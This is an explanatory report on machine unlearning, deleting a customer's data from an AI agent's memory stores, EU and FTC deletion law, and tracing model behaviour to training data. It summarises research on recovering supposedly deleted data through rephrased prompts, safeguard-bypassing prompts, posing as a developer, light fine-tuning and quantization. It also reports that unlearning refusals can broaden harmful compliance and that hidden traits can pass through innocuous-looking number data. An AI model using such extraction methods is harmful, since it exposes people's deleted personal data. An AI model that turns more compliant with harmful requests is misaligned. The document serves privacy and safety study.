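| Gradient ascent | Makes the forget set's text less probable | The information, which other prompts may bring out |
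| Negative preference optimization | The same, with pressure that fades | The same |
| Scrambling internal representations | Makes the model confused on chosen topics | Knowledge of the topic, behind the confusion |
| Knowledge editing | Replaces one answer with another | Effects of the original examples on other answers |
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to reply that it doesn't know | The answer it declines to give |
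| Output filter | Blocks text after the model has written it | Everything, since the weights don't change |

### Recovering what a model was meant to forget

One way to check what remains in a model after deletion is to try to recover it, and the mildest test is to rephrase the question. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023), Patil, Hase and Bansal edited the model GPT-J so that it no longer gave certain facts, then attacked the edited model. One attack rephrased the question, and others looked for traces of the answer in the model's intermediate calculations. An attack counted as successful if the deleted answer appeared within a limited number of guesses, and the attacks recovered deleted facts up to 38% of the time. Yoon and colleagues cite later work in which paraphrases, questions in other languages and prompts designed to bypass safeguards also recovered supposedly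 removed content.

A stronger test is to train the model a little more and see whether the deleted knowledge returns. Łucki, Wei and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), examined a leading unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representations of dangerous topics. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous knowledge. Those examples could not have taught the model about weapons, so the knowledge must have survived in the weights.

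If extra training on the forgotten subject restores a model's knowledge, it may simply have taught the model the material again. To address this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger divided the forgotten facts into two groups that gave no clues about each other. They retrained the model on the first group and tested it on the second. For facts learned in its original training, the model regained 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning.

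They also warned that unlearning looks more robust when the facts being removed were added by fine-tuning, as in many experiments. The retailer added its transcripts that way, so the 88% figure may overstate how much of the transcripts would survive unlearning. The figure applies more directly to the supplier's model.

The third kind of recovery requires no attacker, because it results from quantization, which companies do routinely. Quantization stores each weight with less precision so that a model needs less memory and costs less to run. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's general ability. At full precision, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but after quantization to four bits per weight, they kept 83%.

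Quantization can undo unlearning because it rounds the weights. Unlearning methods that preserve a model's general ability change each weight very little. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.0312 to 0.0309, and the quantized format allows only steps of 0.01. Both values round to 0.03, so the quantized model gets the same weight it would have had without unlearning. If the retailer runs an unlearning procedure in March and passes every test, an engineer who quantizes the model in April to save money could undo most of the unlearning, and the deletion record would not show it.

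### Removal that lasts

Some newer methods resist these attacks better. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues began with an idealised experiment. They took a model that had learned unwanted material and trained it to imitate the outputs of a model that had never seen it. Its behaviour came to closely match the clean model's, but a little fine-tuning restored the unwanted ability.

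This result exposes a gap in the approximate definition of unlearning. Yoon and colleagues allow researchers to measure the distance from a retrained model in either weights or behaviour, but Lee and colleagues' model behaved much like a clean one yet retained the ability. A behavioural measure therefore needs to include behaviour after further training and quantization.

One solution is distillation, in which a new model learns by imitating an existing one's outputs. In experiments, a model that started with random weights and imitated the unlearned model picked up its behaviour but not its hidden ability. A variant that needed less computing power started instead from a copy of the unlearned model with its weights partly corrupted by random noise. At its strongest setting, this variant was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computing power that retraining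 would need. That is a real saving for a developer removing a dangerous subject once, but the method would still be far too expensive for a company that receives deletion requests every week.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the results of unlearning studies depend heavily on which target researchers chose, which data they retained and which recovery tests they ran. They propose that a company set limits before it begins and claim success only if little of the target's influence remains, the model is still useful, and unrelated behaviour has changed little. The company would have to check these conditions against every known route to the data, under each type of attack and again after later updates, and the claim would be unsupported if any test were missing. This is a sensible standard for an audit, although passing these tests would not prove that the model is equivalent to one retrained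 without the data.

Honouring one customer's deletion request in full could also leave another of the retailer's customers more exposed to privacy attacks. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) found that when they removed the training examples most vulnerable to such an attack and retrained, other examples that had been safe became vulnerable. An unusual record stands out relative to the others, so removing the most unusual ones makes the next most unusual stand out.

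Mushtaq and colleagues (2025) found a different side effect in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*. When they made models unlearn their refusals in one area, such as cybersecurity, the models sometimes became more willing to comply with harmful requests in unrelated areas. The experiment removed a behaviour rather than a person's records, so it is weak evidence about what would happen to the retailer's model. Still, it gives the retailer a reason to test the model's behaviour in other areas, as well as the deletion itself, after any edit to the weights.

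### Two different aims

Bogen and colleagues argue that much of the confusion about unlearning comes from using the word for both removing data and suppressing outputs. They describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do. The first is that suppression cannot replace removal. If a law requires a company to take a record out of its training data, the company doesn't comply by suppressing its model's outputs about the record.

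Even if a company removes a phone number from the training data and retrains, the new model may still generate that number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's own photographs in which the character appears.

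The third mismatch is between a model and its outputs. A model retrained without a patient's records may still have learned from many similar patients. If someone types in her age, address and other details, the model might guess correctly about her health. Removing her records can't prevent this, because the guess comes from other people's data combined with the prompt. The fourth concerns what people do with outputs, which no change to the weights can control. The fifth is that deletion may have unintended effects on other outputs.

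Yoon and colleagues want researchers to use "unlearning" only for matching a retrained model on a precisely defined forget set. They say looser usage has distorted how the field measures progress. The TOFU benchmark originally compared each unlearned model with a retrained one. Several later studies used it without that comparison and counted a model as having forgotten if it failed to give the original answers. By that measure, a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score, even though a properly retrained model would still get some answers partly right.

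Suppose a developer trains a model on worked mathematical solutions that the developer had no right to use, and must then make the model unlearn them. The model may stop reproducing the solutions and still be much better at mathematics because of them. If a model retrained without the solutions would lack that skill, the data still influences the original model, even if tests show that it no longer repeats them.

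The argument about terminology is persuasive, and a governance team should record "we retrained without the data" and "we stopped the model from repeating the data" as different claims that need different evidence. But the argument doesn't show that suppression is useless, or even always the second-best option. If the customer's main worry is that strangers could learn her address from the chatbot, a filter may protect her better than retraining, which gives no guarantee about outputs, though a filter wouldn't address a complaint that the retailer used her calls without permission.

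Bogen and colleagues also describe legal support for suppression. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a request to remove links from Google's search results. It accepted measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people in the EU from reaching the links by searching for a person's name, and did not necessarily require Google to delete the information from its underlying storage. Bogen and colleagues expect that a court would judge suppression in an AI model by whether the company had made a reasonable effort and how hard it was to extract the information afterwards. If so, the recovery experiments would become legal evidence of that difficulty.

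A suppression filter that blocks the customer's address has to recognise it, so the retailer may need to keep her address to stop the model from revealing it. A company that relied only on filters would build up a list of the people who had asked it to delete their data.

### A name struck through but legible

A case about a baptismal register may clarify how much suppression Article 17 permits. *EU court adviser says Diocese of Ghent may have to erase* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Belgian man, baptised in 1955, who asked the Catholic diocese of Ghent in 2021 to delete every reference to him from its records. The diocese struck through his data but kept it legible, and noted that he had left the Church. Belgium's data protection authority ordered the diocese to erase the data, the diocese appealed, and a Brussels court referred the matter to the Court of Justice. One of the referred questions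 was whether a note in the margin could satisfy the right to erasure (Court of Justice of the EU, *Hearing*, 2026).

Advocate General Laila Medina answered on 1 October 2026 that it could not. The court's press release, which Rijo quotes, gives her view that striking data through while leaving it legible "does not constitute erasure under the GDPR". She proposed that someone in the man's position may in principle obtain erasure by objecting, unless the church shows compelling legitimate grounds to keep the data. Even then, an exception for archiving or historical research might apply, and the national court would have to weigh the facts. Like Szpunar's opinion, hers isn't binding. The Pillar's *EU bishops conferences await ruling* reported that the judgment could come in late 2026 or early 2027.

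The case concerns church records, so it bears on AI models only by analogy. The analogy is close when a company publishes the weights of a model that it has only trained to refuse. Anyone can download the weights and recover the data with a little fine-tuning, much as anyone who opens the register can read the crossed-out name. The analogy is weaker for a model kept on the company's own servers, since outsiders can only send it prompts. Medina objected that the data remained legible, so one could still argue that suppression amounts to erasure if no one could realistically reverse it. On the evidence so far, few methods that edit weights are that hard to reverse.

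The retailer's position is more like that of the diocese than that of the search engine in the 2019 ruling, which a company might cite to argue for less than full deletion. The search engine linked to pages other people had published, and removing the links did not affect the pages. The retailer recorded the calls and trained the model itself.

### What the Digital Omnibus would allow

EU lawmakers are considering a rule that would explicitly accept suppression in some cases. The Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR's strict limits on special categories of data, such as information about health or religion. Training data collected on a large scale almost inevitably includes such information. The Commission proposed that developers would have to try to avoid collecting it. If they still found it in their datasets or in the model, they "shall remove such data" (text reproduced by the Council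 of European Dentists, CED 2026). According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, if removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer must instead protect the data and keep it from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties.

A later draft from the Cypriot presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, cited re-engineering the AI system or model as an example of disproportionate effort. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, that draft also excluded data collected through users' prompts from the exception.

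The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German summary, reports that sensitive data may be present in training data only as an incidental residue, and that companies must delete any they find. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties. Retraining is nearly always technically possible but often disproportionately expensive, so an exception limited to technical impossibility would rarely excuse a developer from deletion, while one that accepted disproportionate effort would excuse most developers of large models.

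None of this is law yet. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, which KIberblick expects to settle its position in February 2027. The clause could give the retailer an alternative to deleting health data, such as a customer's remark on the phone that her kettle had burned her hand, but it offers no similar alternative for ordinary personal data, such as her address.

Another part of the Council's text could lead to more deletion requests. It would let companies develop and run AI on the basis of their legitimate interests, without asking for consent, and it states that people's right to object applies to all such processing. Under Article 17, a successful objection is a ground for erasure. The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the right to object would apply anyway and that the text adds no material safeguard. Either way, a company that trains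 on people's data without their consent would have to deal with their objections after training, when the data is hardest to remove.

### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has avoided the technical problem of unlearning by requiring companies to delete whole models. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the remedy that makes a wrongdoer give up illegal profits.

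The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition without proper consent and had broken its promise to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts. In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete the deactivated users' photos, the numerical descriptions of faces it had derived from the photos of users who had not consented, and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. A request to delete only the stored photos would not have covered the face data or the models.

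In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled allegations by the FTC and the Justice Department that its weight-loss app for children had collected data from users under 13 without their parents' permission. The company paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data. In 2023 the FTC acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built with them.

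These orders provide a certainty that unlearning lacks, because deleting a file is an ordinary operation that an inspector can check. The orders also remove a company's incentive to collect data unlawfully, train on it and then offer to delete only the original records. But all three cases involved allegations of serious misconduct across a whole service, and the algorithms served a narrow purpose that the company could do without. A regulator would find it much harder to justify ordering the deletion of a general-purpose model used by millions of people because of a few unlawful records in its training data.

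Destruction also depends on the company still controlling every copy. The FTC required Rite Aid to tell third parties to delete the images and algorithms too, which can work when the recipients are a few known suppliers. A developer that has published its model's weights has no list of the people who downloaded them, so it can't notify them all.

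## Deletion from an agent's memory, indexes and past actions

The retailer has a smaller version of the published-weights problem inside its own systems, because the software around its agent copies customers' details between data stores without anyone approving each copy. Each data store is easier to edit than a model's weights, but it is hard to find all the copies and to keep one from restoring the others after they are deleted.

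### One address in eight places

The customer has moved house since the agent refunded her for the kettle. Her complaint, stored in the support database, includes her old address, and she wants the retailer to delete it. The address could now be in eight places.

| Place | How the address got there | After an administrator deletes the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Source record | She wrote it in her complaint | Gone |
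| Text chunks | Software cut the complaint into passages | Still there |
| Embeddings | A model turned each passage into a list of numbers | Still there, and can still match a search |
| Index | Search software filed the passages and their embeddings | Still returns the passage |
| Cached answers | The system saved a reply so that it could reuse it | The system may send the reply again |
| Memory summary | The agent condensed her history into a note | Still there |
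| Backup | A nightly job copied the database | Still there, and can restore the complaint |
| Sent email | The agent asked a courier to collect the kettle | In the courier's mailbox, outside the retailer's control |

Deleting the complaint clears only the first row, unless engineers have linked the other stores to it. Xu and colleagues call this split forgetting, where deletion succeeds in one place but another route still reveals the information, lets someone reconstruct it or leads the system to act on it.

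Restoring a backup can also undo a deletion. If a server fails in June and an engineer restores the May backup, a complaint deleted in between returns, and the next indexing run splits it into passages again. *LEDGER* (2026) describes a memory system for agents that erases both current and past values when a user asks for deletion. But the system does not delete earlier snapshots, cached responses or run logs, so a company using it would have to clear those separately.

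### Tracing the copies

To clear every copy, the retailer has to know what the complaint gave rise to. Xu and colleagues define what a request r requires a company to clear as

Cl(r) = Seed ∪ Desc ∪ Restore

where ∪ means "combined with". Seed is whatever contains the target information directly, here the complaint. Desc is everything derived from it through any number of steps, such as the passages, the embeddings, the cached reply and the agent's note. Restore is anything that could bring the information back, such as the backup. The email may fall within the customer's request even though the retailer can't delete it. In that case, Xu and colleagues want the company to report it as unresolved, and not to redraw the boundary so that the deletion looks complete.

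The formula defines the set, but the software can find the set's members only if it recorded its sources each time it created something new. Recording them is easy for a passage, which comes from one document, and harder for a note that an agent wrote after reading twenty complaints.

*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores these links as a graph. When a deletion request arrives, the system first adds the records to a blocklist so that searches stop returning them. It then follows the links and removes items that came only from the deleted records, but keeps items that have other sources. Blocking first is sensible because a retailer that deleted the complaint at noon and cleared the cache at one o'clock could give out the address for another hour. However, an item kept because it has other sources may still contain deleted information. If the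 agent's note drew on twenty complaints and one is deleted, the note may still contain the address from that complaint, so someone has to rewrite it from the remaining nineteen.

Finding where to start a deletion can also be difficult, because the customer will probably write "please delete my old address" without quoting a record number. For such requests, *LEDGER* uses a language model to match the description to stored facts, and adds any fact that the description names outright. The paper warns that the model may find no match and that "a missed slot [one stored fact] is a privacy failure". Erasing more widely lowers that risk but can also remove details the agent needs, a loss the paper did not measure.

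The retailer must also keep the address from returning. One method is a tombstone, a marker recording that a value was deleted without recording the value. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which stores a keyed fingerprint of the deleted text, a code computed with a secret key. Before the agent writes a new entry to memory, a filter compares the entry's fingerprint with the stored one. The retailer would be able to block addresses without keeping a readable list of them. The filter matches exact characters, though, so it would stop "14 Mill Lane" and let "14 Mill Ln" through. It also checks only new entries, so it can't remove a copy already in memory.

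Xu and colleagues suggest reporting the share of known routes that the company tested and the share that it tested and found clear. If the retailer lists eight routes, tests six and finds five clear, the shares are 75% and 62.5%. A ninth route that nobody listed would not affect either number.

### What survives when the record is gone

Xu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of residue. Content residue is text that someone can still read, such as the address in the agent's note. Behavioural residue is a continuing influence on decisions. For example, if the courier couldn't find the house, the agent might have adopted a rule to phone this customer before any collection. The rule exists because of the address but doesn't contain it. Derivational residue is material someone could use to reconstruct the address, such as a delivery note that mentions the bakery next door.

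The survey by Xu and colleagues identifies three studies that directly test deletion in agents. One of them, *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), measured how much content remained after deletion. The researchers hid the phrase "my private session token is", followed by a random code, in each of 50 long chat histories. The memory system stored the original messages and, in some settings, summaries of the key facts. After deleting the code in various ways, the researchers tried to get the agent to reveal it by asking for it directly, asking what it remembered about the user, and posing as a developer.

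The scores below are for a system that kept key-fact summaries. Each score is the share of attempts that recovered the code from whichever memory layer leaked more.

| What the system deleted | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages only | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Original messages, then wrote new summaries | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Everything containing the code, in both layers | 0.00 | 0.00 |

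Deleting only the original messages did not measurably change leakage from the summaries. There was still leakage after re-summarizing, which the paper attributes to old summaries that the system had not fully removed before writing new ones.

Summaries also reduced leaks before any deletion. On Gemma, an agent that stored only original messages revealed the code in 83% of attempts. With key-fact summaries this fell to 20%, and the agent remembered useful facts almost as well. The summarizer had usually dropped the code, which was a meaningless string. It would probably keep a home address more often, since a customer summary should contain one. The experiment may therefore understate how often an address would survive. It also didn't test caches, or whether the code returned after later conversations.

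Saleh and colleagues found much higher leakage with a different kind of summary. They compared two versions of each agent. One saw a secret code and built a summary before the original record was deleted, while the other went through the same steps without seeing the code. A single direct question recovered the code from the first version in about two thirds of cases and never from the second, so the recovered codes were not guesses. The summaries consisted of the original records joined word for word, which helps explain why the rate was higher than one in five. When the system also removed or rebuilt every summary that had drawn on the deleted record, recovery fell to zero. That result depends on the benchmark's complete record of which summaries used which sources, and few companies are likely to have such a record.

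The same researchers also tested derivational residue. They removed every complete copy of a code but left its three parts in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them. Three models rebuilt between 62% and 99% of the codes.

Real clues are less tidy. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, wrote 456 secrets into long simulated conversations, with ordinary messages scattered around them from which a reader could work out each secret. One pattern was a chain in which a contract names a firm, a filing names the firm's owner, and dinner records name the owner's spouse. To make a secret unrecoverable, a deletion X has to meet two conditions:

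D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S in 𝒮

Deleting a secret requires removing every message that states it outright and at least one message from each minimal combination of other messages that implies it. There were about sixteen such combinations per secret, but they overlapped, so removing three well-chosen messages was enough on average.

Existing memory systems rarely found those three. After the researchers deleted the explicit statements and everything derived from them, a model given the remaining clues still worked out the secret in 85–99% of cases. When a language model then chose ten more messages to delete from twenty candidates, the rate was still 39–76%.

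Testing a deletion by questioning the assistant could easily miss clues left in its memory. In one system, after the first deletion, the assistant answered only 24.3% of the questions using its own search, although the memory contained enough clues to answer 98.7%. A retailer that asked its chatbot for the deleted address would see mostly failures and might conclude that the address was gone, but a better search tool could later find the clues.

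These percentages don't measure how often real secrets can be inferred, because the researchers designed every secret to be inferable. They also don't determine how much the retailer should delete. When an independent fact happens to point to the target, Xu and colleagues include it in the deletion only if the request covers it. That seems right for a delivery note about the bakery, which the retailer may need for other reasons. But the retailer should then tell the customer that it has deleted her address and its copies, not that nobody could work out the address.

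It is harder to test whether a deleted record still affects an agent's behaviour, because there is no text to search for. Xu and colleagues suggest replaying the agent's history without the record and comparing its decisions with the original ones. The comparison is uncertain because, without the complaint, there would have been no refund or courier, and the later conversations would also have gone differently.

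### When memory, weights and tools refill one another

The retailer's agent could learn the address again from other parts of its system. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes three channels that a deletion has to cover: the model's weights, the agent's memory and the tools it can call. Wang and colleagues call movement between the weights and the memory "backflow". If the retailer deletes the agent's note but the model memorized the address in fine-tuning, the model may produce the address in a conversation and the agent may save it as a new note. The address can also move from the memory to the weights if the retailer trains next year's model on the agent's notes.

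Wang and colleagues' method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU), clears memory first and then adjusts the weights. They tested it on a medical model with a memory of 2,000 entries. In a simulated sequence of storing, querying and deleting, the share of searches that returned the deleted entries fell from 100% to 0%. On 100 questions that the system was meant to forget, however, its accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 73.0%.

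The 73.0% score is weaker evidence of failed deletion than it appears, because the questions came from public medical exams, and a model that knows medicine can answer many of them without having seen them. In a related test on another set of exam questions, the system still scored 72.0% after the researchers rebuilt its memory from scratch without the forgotten items. General knowledge doesn't help a model guess a customer's address, so if an agent answered 73% of questions about deleted addresses correctly, the deletion would plainly have failed. SBU therefore shows that blocking entries works for search, but exam questions are a poor test of whether it removes personal data from the whole system.

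In its separate tests of each half, clearing memory alone left accuracy on the forgotten questions at 85.7%, while adjusting the weights alone lowered it to 74.3%. Most of the reduction came from the weights, which an administrator who only cleared the memory would not have changed.

An agent can also use tools to recover information that was deleted from its model, as *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) reports. The paper proposes training the agent not to look for that information. For the retailer, it would usually be simpler and more reliable to delete the address from the systems the agent can search, or to remove the agent's access to them. Training is more useful when the information is on the public web and the agent still needs to search the web for other reasons.

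The remaining study in the survey's group of three, Cheng and Amiri's *Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2025), removed an ability instead of a fact. Its method, ToolDelete, makes a model forget how to use chosen tools. Cheng and Amiri used it to remove a fifth of a 7-billion-parameter model's tools. The model's score on tasks needing those tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while its score with the remaining tools barely changed, from 73.1 to 73.3.

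Unlearning could help a company whose model keeps trying to call a tool that has become unsafe. The company would still need to cancel the tool's credentials, which stops the calls whatever the model has learned. Xu and colleagues also note that the tests did not examine what earlier tool calls had left in files, messages or outside services. If the retailer made its model unlearn the refund tool, last spring's refund would still be in the bank's records.

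### Where to put personal data

Despite these difficulties, data is much easier to delete from external stores than from a model's weights. An administrator can search the agent's memory and delete entries much as in a database table. In the residue study, clearing both layers of memory reduced leakage to zero without retraining.

This is a good reason to keep personal data out of training where the retailer has a choice. The model can learn to handle complaints by fine-tuning on transcripts with names and addresses removed, and the agent can fetch a particular customer's details from a database when it needs them. Xu and colleagues describe a design called Limited Memory Language Models that takes this further by keeping factual values in an external store from the start. They add that the design makes facts easier to edit but provides no rule on whether old values may remain in historical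 records. The retailer would still need a retention rule for its backups.

The advantage also depends on keeping the stores separate from training. If a retailer removes addresses from its transcripts but then fine-tunes a model on agent notes that still contain them, it puts the addresses back into the training data. The company also needs a record of the sources the agent used for each note. Without one, it loses much of the benefit, because it must search every note for every form in which an address might appear.

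The links form a detailed history of where the address went. This history is another record about the customer, and it may contain the address. Storing record numbers in the history instead of values reduces that risk.

### Actions already taken

The email to the courier differs from the other seven copies because the retailer can delete it only from its own sent folder. It can ask the courier to delete the email too, and Article 19 of the GDPR generally requires an organisation to tell recipients about an erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. But if the courier confirms the deletion, the retailer has no proof beyond that reply, and the driver has already read the address.

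The retailer can only compensate for an action like this. Sometimes that nearly reverses the action. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, for example, the retailer can recover the money, although both payments will stay in the accounts. A disclosure is much harder to repair. Xu and colleagues write that compensation "addresses records without undoing disclosure". Even if the retailer apologises to the customer or pays her, the courier still knows where she lived.

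A human clerk could have sent the same email, and nobody could have recalled that one either. For a single email, using an agent makes no difference to whether the disclosure can be reversed, because the recipient has the address either way. Companies had this problem long before they had agents, and the right to erasure never solved it. The clerk might also remember the address, and nobody would expect a deletion request to change that.

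Agents also make deletion harder to manage by copying data to more places. A clerk who arranges a collection usually knows that she has given the address to one courier. An agent doing the same job may also send it to an address checker, a route planner and a translation service, because each tool call passes data to other software. No employee chose those recipients one by one, so the retailer may not know whom to contact when the customer asks for deletion. If the courier replies "collected from 14 Mill Lane", the agent may save that sentence in its notes, which puts the address back in its memory. A clerk's mailbox would hold the same reply, but it wouldn't automatically feed the next customer conversation.

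These differences are of degree, and none of the deletion studies measured whether agents pass personal data to more recipients than clerks do. They still affect what the retailer should do, because a company can deal with disclosures individually after a complaint if its clerks send a few predictable emails, but it can't rely on tracking down the recipients afterwards if its agent makes thousands of tool calls a day.

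The retailer can design some disclosures so that less data leaves its control. The agent could send the courier a reference number and a link to the address, and the retailer could disable the link after the collection. The address would then stay on a system that the retailer controls, though the courier could still copy it. The retailer can't use this method for a payment or a published post, so it has to apply its controls before the agent acts, for example by requiring approval.

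## Lineage: tracing behaviour back to training data

The retailer struggled to delete one address partly because nobody had recorded where the copies went. Organisations also keep lineage records to find out why a result is wrong. Suppose the retailer's fine-tuned model starts giving customers the wrong return limit for a kettle, two years instead of 30 days. The error persists with retrieval switched off, so the index isn't the source. The retailer wants to trace the answer back to the training data, as it would trace a wrong figure in a sales report.

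### What a lineage record proves about data

This is routine for the sales report. In PROV's terms, the report is an entity, the program run that produced it is an activity, and the analyst in charge is an agent. The record shows that the run used the March refunds table and generated the report. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), the specification of this model, presents such records as a basis for judging whether information is reliable. If the table is right and the program adds correctly, the total is right, and anyone who doubts it can run the program again.

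Moreau and Missier note that a chain of use and production is necessary for derivation but not sufficient, because the source must also have influenced the result. An artist may mix some paint and never apply it to the canvas. The artist used the paint while making the painting, but the painting doesn't derive from it. PROV can record influence but has no method for detecting it. For a sales total, someone can detect it by reading the program. Training used all of the retailer's transcripts, so nobody can tell from that fact alone which ones influenced the answer about kettles.

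The retailer might use a lineage record to support the claim that it knows what went into the model, that it knows which transcripts caused a particular answer, or that the model will behave well because the transcripts are sound. For the sales report, these three claims hardly differ, because anyone with the table and the program can work out the total and each row's share of it. But someone with all of a model's training data and the training program still has to train the model and test it to learn how it behaves.

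### Knowing what went in

Recording inputs works for models much as it does for other data. Akhtar and Freeman mention datasheets, in which a dataset's producers describe how they collected and processed it. The retailer can write one for its transcripts, covering the dates of the calls, what callers agreed to and which details it removed. It can also record the original model, the training settings and the version of the training program. These are all files or settings that don't change after training.

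The retailer knows much less about the general-purpose model it started from. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of such models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to exercise their rights, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum that providers must disclose. The Commission's AI Office (2025) stressed in slides about the template that the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, and should take account of trade secrets. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained powers to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of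 global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

California has a similar law, AB 2013. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) considers an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its chatbot Grok on her drawings. A summary published under the law may tell her a dataset's source and when the data was collected, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. In November 2026, xAI asked an appeals court to block the state from enforcing the law against it.

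Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, objects that such disclosures don't reveal the practices, standards and reasons that shaped the datasets. That is a fair criticism of the summaries, but it isn't evidence that lineage fails for models, because developers could record and publish much more than the law requires. The retailer's problem is that the earliest part of its model's lineage is a short public document it can't check.

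### Estimating which examples caused an answer

One way to investigate the kettle answer is to search the training data for its wording. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. It highlights stretches of an answer that also appear word for word in the training text. This helps find memorized passages, but a match with a stock phrase doesn't prove that the matching passage caused the answer. The model may also have learned the two-year rule from calls in which agents accepted old kettles without stating it.

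*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes training-data attribution as estimating how a model's output would change if someone removed a training example or gave it a different weight. The direct method is to remove one transcript, fine-tune again and compare the answers. Testing each of 100,000 transcripts this way would take 100,000 rounds of fine-tuning.

Influence functions estimate the change without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula, which for a training example z and an answer y is

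I(z, y) = g(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient for the training example z, a list with one number per weight showing how a small change in that weight would affect the model's error on z. g(y) is the corresponding gradient for y, the answer under investigation. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z probably also made y more likely. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradients change as the weights change, and its inverse gives more importance to directions in which the training data barely constrains the model.

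The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, that is about 4.9 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. Practical methods replace the Hessian with something simpler, and the crudest leave it out and compare only the gradients. These shortcuts have made attribution practical for fine-tuning data. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors, using a small model and only its last four layers. Attribution is much harder for the data used in a large model's original training. Even with models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, Sindlinger and colleagues scored only a sample of the sentences, because scoring all of them would have taken too much computation.

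They also tested whether the methods find the right examples. They removed every sentence with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained a second model on the rest. If only the original model had learned the construction, the removed sentences were presumably responsible. They then counted how many of the ten sentences each method ranked as most influential had been removed.

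The results depended heavily on what the model had learned. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property. For matching "himself" or "herself" to the right noun, the best figure was 30%, while an ordinary word search found relevant sentences every time. For facts, such as which city is a country's capital, the figure was at most 35%. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still loosely relevant. On Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten from one leading method mentioned only half of the fact, for example Paris without France.

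The experiment also casts doubt on whether every answer has a small set of causes. When the researchers removed the sentences that supported facts in the Wikipedia data, accuracy on those facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Their filter may have missed some supporting sentences, but the models could also have inferred the facts from related facts or guessed from common answers. The models were small, so the percentages may not hold for much larger ones.

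Researchers also disagree about which methods work best. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* notes that word search outperforms gradient methods on some benchmarks but does worse on others. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim about influence, even when other methods give negative results. Each side in a copyright dispute might do this. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) calls finding the most influential training data "a fundamental open problem".

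Unlike most litigants, the retailer can check the method's results. It could read the fifty transcripts that rank highest for the kettle answer, remove those in which staff accepted late returns, and fine-tune again. If the mistake disappears over several training runs, the retailer has good evidence that those transcripts contributed to it. The same check on the supplier's original training would usually be far too expensive.

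### A preference hidden in numbers

Organisations use lineage to trace an answer after something has gone wrong. They also use it in advance, when they approve a dataset and assume that a model trained on it will be acceptable. Several experiments since 2025 undermine that assumption, including some in which a reviewer could read every training example and find nothing wrong.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. For example, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a properly formatted list, then fine-tuned a "student", which started as a copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named owls more often than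 it had before the fine-tuning.

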